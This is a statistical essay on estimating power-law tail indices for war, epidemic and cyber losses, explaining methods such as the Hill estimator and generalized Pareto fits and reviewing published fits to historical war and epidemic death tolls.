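# Infinite-mean estimates for war deaths, epidemic deaths and cyber losses, and what they imply for AI-enabled catastrophes

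## Tail indices, infinite means and how they are estimated

A power law is a statistical model for quantities that vary enormously in size. Under a power law, an event ten times larger than another is rarer by a fixed factor, whatever their sizes. Researchers have fitted power laws to deaths in wars, deaths in epidemics and losses from cyber incidents. Several of them found very large events so common, relative to small ones, that the fitted model has no finite average. Under such a model, taken literally, the expected loss from the next event is infinite.

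In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of past events is a poor guide to the future, because a single new event can outweigh all the earlier ones combined. Nobody expects an infinite number of deaths. Whether the mean is infinite depends on one number, the tail index, which is hard to estimate.

AI has no long record of catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, so anyone who wants a number has to borrow a reference class, a set of past events used to judge the probability and size of a new kind of event. Wars, epidemics and cyber incidents are the recorded disasters that people most often compare with what AI might cause, such as an engineered pandemic or an automated attack on computer networks. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) lists all three among infinite-mean examples drawn from the literature on finance, insurance and neighbouring fields.

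### The survival function and the Pareto tail

The survival function S(x) gives the probability that an event is larger than x. In the simplest power law, the Pareto distribution, it is

S(x) = (u/x)^α, for x at or above u.

Here u is the threshold, the size above which the model applies, and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, events ten times larger are a hundred times rarer. With α = 1 they are ten times rarer, and with α = 0.6 only about four times rarer. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the survival function is a straight line with slope −α.

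Real data seldom follow this line over their whole range, so analysts fit the model only to events above a threshold. These events are called exceedances, and their number is k. Chen and Wang use the mathematical definition, which is looser still. They count a distribution as a power law if S(x) = L(x)/x^α, where L changes so slowly that L(tx)/L(x) approaches one for large x. The index then describes only the far end of the tail, where data are scarcest.

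### Why the mean diverges

The probability density of the Pareto distribution, the negative slope of the survival function, is f(x) = α u^α x^(−α−1). To find the mean, multiply by x and integrate. Stopping the integral at some large size M shows what goes wrong:

∫ x f(x) dx from u to M = α u^α ∫ x^(−α) dx = [α u^α / (1 − α)] × [M^(1−α) − u^(1−α)].

If α is above one, the exponent of M is negative, so its term vanishes as M grows and the mean converges to αu/(α − 1). If α is below one, the exponent is positive and the integral grows without limit. At α = 1, the integral is u ln(M/u), which also grows without limit, but very slowly.

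The mean can be split into contributions from bands of event size, each band ten times higher than the one before. With α = 1.5, each band adds about a third as much as the previous one, so the total converges. With α = 1, all bands add the same amount. With α = 0.6, each band adds 2.5 times as much as the previous one, because the events grow in size faster than they become rare. The St. Petersburg lottery, an old puzzle in decision theory, is an example with α = 1. It pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n), so each of the infinitely many possible prizes contributes one dollar to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite.

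The variance depends on the mean of x², for which the integrand is proportional to x^(1−α). The integral converges only when α is above two, so an index above one and at most two gives a finite mean but an infinite variance.

An obvious objection to infinite-mean models is that losses cannot be infinite. No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, and Chen and Wang grant that there is only so much money to lose. They answer that infinite-mean models often fit the observed losses better anyway. Imposing a limit does make the mean finite, but the formula with M in it shows that the mean then depends heavily on the limit the analyst chooses. In an invented example with a threshold of 1,000 deaths and α = 0.6, the median event kills about 3,200 people. The mean is about 860,000 if only events below 8 billion deaths are counted, and about 340,000 if the limit is lowered to 800 million.

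Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, build their estimate on this limit. They set a lower bound L and an upper bound H, the world's population, and replace each death toll Y with

φ(Y) = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

The new variable has no upper bound, so an infinite-mean tail is logically possible. For tolls far below H, the change is tiny. With H at 7.7 billion, a toll of 150 million becomes about 151.5 million. They fit the tail to the transformed data, then undo the transformation and compute the expected toll under the bound, which they call the shadow mean. The shadow mean is finite, so it can be used in calculations, but it depends on the fitted tail, which is uncertain, and on the choice of H.

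### What an infinite mean does to data

Any actual record has a finite average, even if the distribution that produced it has an infinite mean. A sign to look for is an average that does not settle as the record grows.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a rough argument for how fast the sample average drifts. The largest of n events should be near the size that a single event exceeds with probability 1/n. Setting that probability, (u/x)^α, equal to 1/n gives x = u n^(1/α). When α is below one, this grows faster than n and the few largest events dominate the total, so the total also grows as n^(1/α). Dividing by n shows that the typical average grows as n^(1/α − 1). At α = 0.6 the exponent is two thirds, so ten times as much data multiplies the typical average by about 4.6, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by about 21.

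"Typical" here means the median over many imagined records of the same length. Within a single record, the average falls during quiet years and jumps when an event exceeds all earlier ones. Brown and Tukey proved in *Some Distributions of Sample Means* that, for distributions with very long tails, the distribution of the sample mean gets flatter as the sample grows, and the mean is less informative than a single observation. For example, the average of n draws from the Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 0.5, has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by n.

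The effect can be mistaken for a trend in the underlying risk. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach. They calculated that cumulative losses would therefore grow as time to the power 1.4, even if breaches arrived at a constant rate and did not become more dangerous individually.

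### Three conventions for one number

Published exponents follow three conventions, and confusing them can make an infinite mean look finite. The tail index α is the exponent of the survival function S(x). The shape parameter ξ, used in most of extreme value statistics, is 1/α. The density exponent is the exponent of the density f(x), and it equals 1 + α because differentiating S(x) lowers the power by one. The mean is infinite when α is at most 1, which is equivalent to ξ being at least 1 or the density exponent being at most 2.

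| Tail index α | Shape ξ | Density exponent | Mean | Typical average after tenfold more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.5 | infinite | 10 times higher |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.6 | infinite | 4.6 times higher |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.7 | infinite | 2.7 times higher |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.8 | infinite | 1.8 times higher |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | infinite | slow logarithmic growth |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.5 | finite | settles |

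Maillart and Sornette's 0.7 is a survival exponent, so it is already a tail index. Cirillo and Taleb report ξ = 1.62 for epidemic deaths, and the reciprocal gives an α of about 0.62. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists an exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of wars, measured as battle deaths relative to the population of the countries that fought. This is a density exponent, so subtracting one gives an α of 0.80.

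The symbol α does not always mean the tail index. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard reference on fitting power laws, uses α for the density exponent, so its remark that α usually lies between 2 and 3 means a tail index between 1 and 2. Cirillo and Taleb cite that paper for the relation α = 1/ξ, but in its notation the correct relation is α = 1 + 1/ξ. From here on, α always means the tail index.

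### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator rests on a convenient fact. If X follows a Pareto tail above u, then the probability that ln(X/u) exceeds y is the probability that X exceeds u e^y, which is e^(−αy). So the logarithm of an exceedance relative to the threshold follows an exponential distribution, and the mean of that distribution is 1/α, or ξ. To estimate ξ, take the average of those logarithms:

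ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(x_i/u), and α̂ = 1/ξ̂.

Suppose eight cyber incidents cost 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 million dollars. Five of these losses exceed a threshold of 5 million dollars. Divided by the threshold, they are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20. Their natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 1.792, 2.079 and 2.996, which add up to 8.946. Dividing this sum by five gives ξ̂ = 1.79, and the reciprocal is α̂ = 0.56. If this estimate is right, the expected loss is infinite.

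With the threshold at 20, three losses remain, at 1.5, 2 and 5 times the threshold, and the estimate becomes α̂ = 1.11, which implies a finite mean. With the threshold at 1, it is 0.36. Three or five observations are too few to establish whether the mean is finite, and the standard error at k = 5 is nearly half the estimate. But the sensitivity to the threshold persists in larger samples. The largest loss has a limited effect because the estimator uses its logarithm. Doubling it from 100 to 200 million, with the threshold at 5, lowers α̂ only from 0.56 to 0.52.

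For an exact Pareto tail, the Hill formula also gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of α under which the observed data are most probable. When the tail is only approximately Pareto, the estimate can be biased, and *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) calls it dangerous for that reason. The estimate also changes when a constant is added to every loss, although the true tail index of a power law does not. Adding 10 million to each of the eight losses, threshold included, raises α̂ from 0.56 to 0.97.

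### Maximum likelihood for the generalized Pareto distribution

The generalized Pareto distribution removes the dependence on zero by working with excesses, the amounts by which events pass the threshold. For an excess y it has

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

with the shape ξ as before and a scale parameter σ. When ξ is positive the far tail falls as y^(−1/ξ), a power law with index 1/ξ. When ξ is zero the formula becomes an exponential distribution, and when ξ is negative there is a largest possible loss. The reason for using this particular formula is a theorem of the 1970s, due to Pickands, Balkema and de Haan: for a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises.

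To fit it, subtract the threshold from each exceedance to get the excesses y_1 to y_k. For any trial values of ξ and σ, the log-likelihood of the data is

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξy_i/σ),

and a computer searches for the pair that makes it largest. The search has a simpler form. Write θ for the ratio ξ/σ. For any fixed θ, the best ξ is the average of ln(1 + θy_i), which leaves only θ to find. If θ happens to equal 1/u, then 1 + θy_i is just x_i/u and the formula is Hill's. The Hill estimator is therefore a generalized Pareto fit in which the analyst has fixed the scale in advance.

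Estimating the scale separately can greatly change the estimate of ξ. The five excesses in the made-up sample are 5, 15, 25, 35 and 95, and their likelihood peaks at a ξ of about −0.2, which implies that losses cannot exceed about 200 million dollars. Hill's formula gave 1.79 on the same five losses. Five losses are too few to fit two parameters reliably, but the example shows how much a Hill estimate can depend on the assumption that the tail is exactly Pareto above the threshold.

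### Rank-size regression

The oldest method fits a straight line to a plot of the logarithm of each loss's rank against the logarithm of its size. Losses above the threshold are ranked from largest to smallest, starting at 1. A loss's rank divided by the number of losses approximates the survival function at that size, so the points should fall along a straight line, and the negative of its slope estimates α.

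Ordinary least squares underestimates the slope in small samples. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2011), in *Rank-1/2*, showed that regressing ln(rank − 1/2) rather than ln(rank) on ln(size) largely corrects this. They also found that the standard error reported by regression software is badly wrong, and recommend b√(2/n) instead, where b is the slope and n is the number of observations. For the five largest made-up losses, the plain regression gives a slope of 0.73 and the corrected one gives 0.99.

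Fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes is much worse than regressing on ranks. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from power laws with a tail index of 1.5, and line fits to the histograms gave indices between about 0.2 and 0.5. Those estimates imply an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite. Their regressions on ranks gave 1.49 and 1.57, close to the true value.

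### Choosing the threshold

All these methods need a threshold. Raising it excludes more of the events that do not follow the tail distribution, but also leaves fewer events to fit, which makes the estimate less stable.

Many analysts choose the threshold by eye. A Hill plot shows the Hill estimate for every possible k, and the analyst reads the estimate where the curve is flat. A parameter stability plot does the same for the generalized Pareto shape. Chen and Wang mention a rough rule that k should be 1 to 5 percent of the sample, which is of little use for a record as small as Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics. Clauset and colleagues proposed an automatic method that fits a power law above each candidate threshold and keeps the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed distributions. In their simulations, it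 worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail.

*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and finds none entirely satisfactory. In most data the bulk of the distribution shades gradually into the tail, so there is no correct threshold to find. Belzile and Davison ran most of the methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. Methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution gave estimates of the shape parameter ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, and methods built mostly on Hill's estimator gave 0.20 to 0.51. Estimates of the rainfall to expect once in a century ran from 108 to 125 mm in the first group and from 48 to 348 mm in the second. The estimates varied this much even though the record was long and clean and its extremes were fairly mild. In their simulations, maximum likelihood also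 got worse once ξ reached 0.5, in tails they regard as rare in practice. An infinite mean requires a ξ of at least 1.

A straight stretch on logarithmic axes does not establish a power law either. The usual alternative is the log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean and variance. Under it, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A log-normal bends downward on logarithmic axes, but the bend can be very gentle. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 3, the local density exponent rises by only about 0.26 with each tenfold increase in size, which is hard to see over one or two factors of ten. Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight.

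### Two diagnostic plots

The mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold v, the average amount by which larger events exceed v. If a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below one fits above u, the theoretical value is

e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ),

a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). A rising line suggests a power law and a flat one an exponential tail. In the made-up sample the mean excess is 35 at a threshold of 5, then 37.5 at 10, 36.7 at 20 and 40 at 30. That is nearly flat, which fits with the likelihood's finding no heavy tail there.

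The formula breaks down when ξ is one or more, because the mean excess is then infinite at every threshold and the plot has no finite value to estimate. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) shows that the plot of a large sample approaches a fixed line when ξ is below one, but a random curve when ξ is above one. The curve rises as the threshold to the power 1/ξ, its height is random, and it can easily look like a rising line. Cirillo and Taleb present a rising mean-excess plot of their 72 epidemics, with three points left out, as a sign of a fat tail. The plot is evidence against an exponential tail, but if ξ is above one, as they estimate, it cannot be used to check the fit.

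The maximum-to-sum plot tests more directly whether the mean is finite. After each event, it shows the largest loss so far divided by the total so far. If the mean is finite, this ratio must shrink toward zero, because the total grows faster than the largest loss. If α is below one, the ratio keeps fluctuating, because the two grow at the same rate. At α = 0.6, the total of a long record averages only 2.5 times its largest loss, and adding more events doesn't change that multiple. For the eight made-up losses, the final ratio is 100/209, or 0.48.

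Cirillo and Taleb drew this plot for the death tolls of their epidemics and for the second, third and fourth powers of those tolls, which test the higher moments. None of the four ratios went to zero, which they took as a sign that even the mean is infinite. But the ratio can fall very slowly even when the mean is finite. At α = 1.2 it shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many events. Seventy-two epidemics are too few to distinguish that case from an infinite mean by looking at the curve.

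## Fits to the recorded deaths in wars

Most statistical work on the size of wars goes back to the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who collected "deadly quarrels" of every size, from murders to world wars, and found that two power laws described them. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives his density exponents as about 2.4 from murders up to events with about 1,000 dead, and about 1.5 above that. Subtracting one gives tail indices of 1.4 for the smaller quarrels and 0.5 for wars. Only the index for wars is below 1, which implies an infinite mean. With an index of 0.5, wars that exceed a given death toll are only about three times as common as wars that exceed ten times that toll.

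Richardson also claimed that wars break out at random, with the same chance of a new one every year. Researchers now call his claim about the sizes of wars Richardson's law. Together the two claims make a stationary model, one whose rules do not change over time.

### Clauset's test on wars between states

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War catalogue, the most common source in this field. War sizes are measured in battle deaths and range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 for the Second World War.

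Clauset set the threshold at 7,061 battle deaths, using an automatic method he helped develop. For the 51 wars above it, the density exponent is 1.53 ± 0.07, a tail index of 0.53. He then simulated many data sets from the fitted power law, and 78 percent of them matched it worse than the real wars did (p = 0.78), so the test gives no reason to reject the power law. But the test is weak with only 51 wars, and the result does not rule out other heavy-tailed distributions. Below the threshold the distribution bends slightly, and Clauset does not claim a power law there.

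Removing the Second World War raises the index only slightly, from 0.53 to about 0.57. Hill's formula divides the number of wars by the sum of the logarithms of their sizes relative to the threshold. For 51 wars and an index of 0.53, that sum is about 96, and the Second World War contributes less than 8 of it.

Under the stationary model, Clauset calculates a 43 percent chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. This much-quoted number depends little on the power law. One of the 95 recorded wars was that large, and a new war began every 1.91 years on average, so simple counting gives about 42 percent. The power law matters for wars larger than any in the record. Extending the fitted line gives about a 13 percent chance per century of a war with ten times the battle deaths of the Second World War. That chance falls to about 3 percent if the true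 index is two standard errors higher and rises to over 40 percent if it is two standard errors lower.

### Two thousand years of conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record, covering 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each caused more than 3,000 deaths. The first is Boudicca's revolt against the Romans and the last is the war against Islamic State. They counted civilians as well as soldiers and included mass killings by the regimes of Stalin and Mao. The Second World War is again the largest event, but its toll of about 73 million deaths is more than four times the figure in Clauset's data.

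Many of the older figures are guesses. For the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, the data set has a low estimate of 8 million deaths, a middle one of 13 million and a high one of 36 million.

Cirillo and Taleb analysed both the raw death tolls and rescaled ones. To rescale a toll, they divided it by the world population at the time and multiplied the result by 7.2 billion, the population in 2015. Rescaling enlarges the tolls of ancient wars the most. The toll of the Second World War rises to about 228 million, while that of China's Three Kingdoms wars in the third century rises from an estimated 38 million, or 19 percent of humanity, to more than 1.3 billion.

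They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood. In the raw figures, 331 conflicts lie above a threshold of 25,000 deaths, and the shape parameter ξ is 1.50 (standard error 0.12), which gives a tail index, 1/ξ, of 0.67. In the rescaled figures, with a threshold of 145,000 deaths, ξ is 1.59 (standard error 0.13) and the tail index is 0.63. Both values of ξ are at least four standard errors above one. The logarithmic transformation they use to calculate shadow means changes ξ only in the third decimal place, because no war has come close to killing everyone.

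Because the data are poor, they tested how much errors could change the result. They randomly deleted up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and repeated this 100,000 times. In more than 99 percent of these trials, ξ stayed well above one. It fell below one only when most of the deleted conflicts came from the extreme tail, such as the two world wars. They also drew 100,000 bootstrap samples, in which some conflicts appear several times and others not at all, and ξ was one or less in under 0.5 percent of them. Replacing each toll with a random number between its lowest and highest estimates barely changed ξ.

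The fit depends mainly on the logarithms of the death tolls, which helps explain the last result. An error of a factor of three changes a toll's natural logarithm by about 1.1, whether the war killed thirty thousand people or thirty million. Such errors mostly cancel if they go in both directions. None of these tests can detect a systematic error, for example if chroniclers recorded the great wars of antiquity and ignored the small ones.

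### Other databases

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted three more datasets by maximum likelihood. The density exponents were 1.54 for the battle deaths compiled by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), 1.63 for Correlates of War data that include civil and colonial wars, and 1.64 for the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). The tail indices are therefore 0.54, 0.63 and 0.64.

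The events behind the PRIO figure are almost certainly single years of conflicts rather than whole wars, so a long war enters the fit as many separate events. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count 1,957 events in that database for 1946–2008. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) sorted a slightly later version of the database into 321 conflicts totalling 1,833 years of fighting. The 1,306 UCDP events, from only 26 years, are probably also single years of conflicts.

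The Second World War accounts for 41 percent of the 40.2 million deaths recorded in the 662 wars in the Correlates of War data. This maximum-to-sum ratio means that the total is 2.4 times the largest event, close to the average of 2.5 for a tail index of 0.6. One ratio from one record is weak evidence, but it fits the other estimates.

In *War Size Distribution*, González-Val (2014) also used Correlates of War and UCDP data. The estimated index was always below one, and González-Val reported strong support for a power law. In the version published later, González-Val (2016) found only moderate support for a power law and could not reject a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean.

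One study, *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi, 2018), did find an index above one. It used a catalogue of wars from 1400 to 2000 compiled by the political scientist Peter Brecke. A log-normal fitted the raw death tolls best. A power law with an index of 0.60 matched the middle of the distribution, but among the largest wars the index was 1.12, which would make the mean finite. With each toll divided by world population, a single power law with an index of 0.89 fitted the whole range.

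The estimate of 1.12 comes from a least-squares fit to the survival curve. Neighbouring points on that curve share almost all the same wars, so the close fit doesn't show that the estimate is precise, and it has no usable standard error. It could easily be compatible with an index of 0.9. Still, a log-normal distribution or a practical limit on the size of wars would produce a slope that steepens toward the largest wars.

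| Study | Events | Deaths counted | Threshold | k | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson, in Fagan and colleagues | deadly quarrels | all types | about 1,000 | not given | 0.5 |
| Clauset | 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003 | battle | 7,061 | 51 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, raw | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | all | 25,000 | 331 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, rescaled | same | all, per capita | 145,000 | not given | 0.63 ± 0.05 |
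| Cirillo and Taleb, raw, since 1500 | 504 conflicts | all | 25,000 | not given | 0.71 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, rescaled, since 1500 | same | all, per capita | 145,000 | not given | 0.68 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, PRIO | 1,957 probable conflict-years, 1946–2008 | battle, low estimates | 1,000 | not given | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, Correlates of War | 662 wars of all types, 1816–2007 | mixed | 3,000 | not given | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
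| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, UCDP | 1,306 probable conflict-years, 1989–2014 | battle | 1,000 | not given | 0.64 ± 0.07 |
| Martelloni and colleagues, middle range | wars, 1400–2000 | as catalogued | not given | not given | 0.60 |
| Martelloni and colleagues, far tail | same | as catalogued | not given | not given | 1.12 |
| Martelloni and colleagues, per capita | same | as catalogued, per capita | whole range | not given | 0.89 |

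The rows agree surprisingly well for such different data. But they are not independent, because most of them include the same world wars and several draw on the same catalogue.

### Battle deaths or all deaths

Counting all deaths instead of battle deaths can change the index, because the ratio between the two varies greatly from war to war. If the ratio were constant, the threshold and the size of every war would grow by the same factor, and the index would stay the same. The ratio is a little over four for the Second World War. For the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, Fagan and colleagues find about 111,000 battle deaths in the Correlates of War data, which cover only the later phase of the war, while the usual estimates of all deaths are 20 to 30 million, which gives a ratio of around 200. Counting all deaths moves the rebellion from one large war among others to one of the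 worst events in history.

Some catalogues mix battle deaths with total excess deaths. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, note that the Correlates of War figures for civil and colonial wars often resemble total excess deaths, whereas those for wars between states are battle deaths. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, used a list of 570 wars with the same problem, and had to assume that no size was wrong by more than half an order of magnitude, a factor of about three. The Taiping figures show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Clauset's 95 interstate wars mostly avoid mixing the two measures, which is a good reason to give his estimate more weight than its small sample would suggest.

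Another reason he left out civil wars is that they have different causes and fewer of them become very large. Clauset and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 93,334 battle deaths per war in the 38 interstate wars since 1946, and 20,858 in the 191 civil wars. A fit to all wars together describes a mixture of the two, and the largest interstate wars dominate its far tail.

### Where one war ends and the next begins

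Historians decide what counts as one war. Cirillo and Taleb worry about "named" conflicts such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War, where one name covers generations of separate campaigns. They considered splitting long conflicts into 25-year pieces, but saw no reason to prefer 25 years to 17. Modern wars raise the same problem. Fagan and colleagues ask whether the two world wars should count as one conflict, and whether the Japanese invasion of Manchuria in 1931 belongs to the Second World War.

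Such choices can raise or lower the index. Suppose Clauset's data recorded the Second World War as ten equal campaigns, each with about 1.7 million battle deaths. The data would then have nine more very large events, and Hill's formula would give an index of about 0.42 instead of 0.53. If the data instead recorded the war as a thousand equal battles, each with about 17,000 deaths, the index would rise to about 1.1 and the fitted distribution would have a finite mean.

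The published estimates apply to whole wars, as historians define them, not to outbreaks of violence in general. For events within a single war, *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports density exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5, or tail indices of 1.5 to 2.5. According to *Unifying casualty distributions within and across conflicts*, these differ from the whole-war estimates because each war's total combines many events.

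### Wars missing from the record

Of Cirillo and Taleb's 565 conflicts, 61 took place in the fifteen centuries before 1500, or about one every 25 years, and 504 have taken place since, or roughly one a year. The earlier rate is implausibly low. Cirillo and Taleb accept that many conflicts are missing, including every war among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, but they argue that historians are unlikely to have overlooked a war with a million deaths in Europe, Asia or Africa.

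That is plausible, but if the missing wars are mostly small, large ones are over-represented in the record and the tail looks heavier than it was. The paper's figures give some support for this. For the period since 1500, ξ is 1.41 rather than 1.50 on raw figures and 1.47 rather than 1.59 on rescaled ones, which raises the tail indices to 0.71 and 0.68. The shift is small and in the expected direction, and the mean is still infinite.

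The modern record has gaps too. Spagat and colleagues criticise the Correlates of War list of interstate wars because, for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, it includes only wars in which Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913. They prefer Project Mars, a newer database by the political scientist Jason Lyall, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011.

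Spagat and colleagues do not estimate a tail index, but their counts are enough to calculate a rough one. Half of the 252 wars have more than 4,178 battle deaths by the low estimates, and 14 have more than 100,000. Between those two sizes, the survival function falls with an index of about 0.69. This describes the middle of the distribution more than its tail, but it suggests that Clauset's index would still be below one if the missing colonial wars were included.

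### Absolute numbers or shares of world population

Dividing deaths by world population lowers Cirillo and Taleb's index slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63. It has a larger effect in Brecke's catalogue, where a single index of 0.89 replaces separate values of 0.60 and 1.12. Both per-capita indices are below one.

The dispute over whether to measure wars by absolute or per-capita deaths is mostly about trends. Spagat and colleagues consider both measures useful, and treat a war's per-capita size as roughly the chance that a random person alive at the time would die in it. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes everyone on Earth contributes equally to every war. If Canada's population doubled, he notes, a war in Yemen would have to kill more people to keep the same per-capita size. World population has also grown so much in two centuries that per-capita figures will nearly always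 show a decline, even if wars have not changed. Absolute deaths are the more direct guide to how many people the next war could kill. Per-capita deaths are a guide to this only if deaths grow in proportion to population, and Clauset finds little evidence that they do.

### Whether the process changed after 1945

Every fit in the table pools wars from before and after 1945, except those to Richardson's data, which end in the 1940s, and to the PRIO and UCDP data, which begin after 1945. If wars since 1945 have come from a milder distribution, the pooled index overstates the present risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined, citing in particular the absence of war between great powers since 1945.

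Cirillo and Taleb reply that the quiet has not lasted long enough to prove anything. In their raw data, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, with great variation. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb simulated sequences of wars from a power law with an index of 0.54, starting each sequence with an event the size of the Second World War. He found that the apparent decline since that war was well within the range of random variation. But his test is unlikely to detect a real decline, because the simulated trends varied so widely that the observed one would have had to be more than four times as steep to count as significant.

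Clauset's version is more informative. He defined large wars as the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 of them from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the real starting dates and drawing the size of each war at random from the whole record. In 62 percent of the simulations, some stretch was at least as long and as peaceful as the real one after 1940. He estimated that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view in 2019. According to Spagat and colleagues, Braumoeller and Clauset each fitted separate power laws to the wars before and after the Second World War, and neither could reject the hypothesis that the slopes were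 equal.

Others have found a change by looking at more than the tail. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full distribution of battle deaths and identified 1950 as the most likely turning point. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. Without assuming a particular distribution, Fagan and colleagues found changes around 1910 and 1950, which set the period of the world wars apart as unusually violent. Using absolute deaths, van Weezel found that the average probability of a decline never exceeded 0.37, whatever year he chose as the turning point, but using per-capita deaths, he found that it exceeded 0.66 for every turning point from 1940 on.

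The strongest evidence of a decline is in how often wars start. In the Project Mars data, Spagat and colleagues count about 1.34 new wars a year up to 1950 and 0.8 a year over the next 61 years (49 wars), a difference far too large to be due to chance. They find no good evidence that the deadliest quarter of wars became less frequent in absolute terms, but they add that their test would probably miss such a slowdown. Even for wars above the median size, it would detect a 30 percent slowdown less than half the time.

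Fewer wars would mean fewer expected deaths per decade under any model with a finite mean, but would not change the tail index, which describes how large a war gets once it has started. Showing that the index has risen above one would require fitting the tail to post-war data alone, and Clauset's five large wars since 1940 would give a standard error of nearly half the estimate. The PRIO and UCDP fits use only data from after 1945, and their indices of 0.54 and 0.64 are no higher than the pooled ones. These fits are the best available evidence that the tail has stayed heavy, although they probably measure years of fighting rather than wars.

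None of these estimates includes the wars of the 2020s. Clauset and colleagues still used the fit to 1823–2003 in their 2025 study. Recent wars could hardly change that fit. With the threshold held at 7,061 battle deaths, one additional war with 500,000 would lower the index from 0.53 to 0.52, and ten additional wars with 10,000 each would raise it to 0.61. Raising the index to one would require about 70 additional wars with 10,000 battle deaths each and none larger. At the historical rate of wars above the threshold, that many would take more than two centuries.

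## Fits to the recorded deaths in epidemics

Estimates for epidemics are based on far fewer large events than those for wars. Two data sets cover many diseases over several centuries. Both give a tail index below one, though with less certainty than the war data do.

### Seventy-two epidemics since 429 BC

For their 2020 study, Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death, which they put at 137.5 million deaths, accounts for 39 percent of all the deaths listed, and the five largest epidemics together account for 87 percent.

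Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at about 200,000 deaths, which leaves 25 epidemics, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood. The shape parameter ξ is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so the tail index is about 0.62. This estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above one, compared with at least four in their war data, so the epidemic data are quite compatible with a finite mean. The standard error of such a fit is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of epidemics above the threshold. For an estimate of 1.62 to be two standard errors above one, k would have to be about 70, nearly three times its current value. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite, but they prefer to treat it as infinite because of the Hill plot and the maximum-to-sum plot.

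To test whether bad data could explain the result, they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20 percent, refitted the tail, and repeated this 10,000 times. ξ stayed above one every time, with an average of 1.62 and a standard deviation of 0.10. They also deleted between one and seven epidemics at random, again 10,000 times, and drew the same conclusion.

This support is weaker than it looks, because an error of 20 percent is small for epidemic death tolls. Cirillo and Taleb give ranges of 25 to 100 million deaths for the plague of Justinian and 17 to 100 million for the 1918 influenza. Changing the tolls also measures only the effect of miscounting. The standard error of 0.52 measures how much the estimate would vary if history had produced a different set of large epidemics, and it is five times as large as the variation from changing the tolls.

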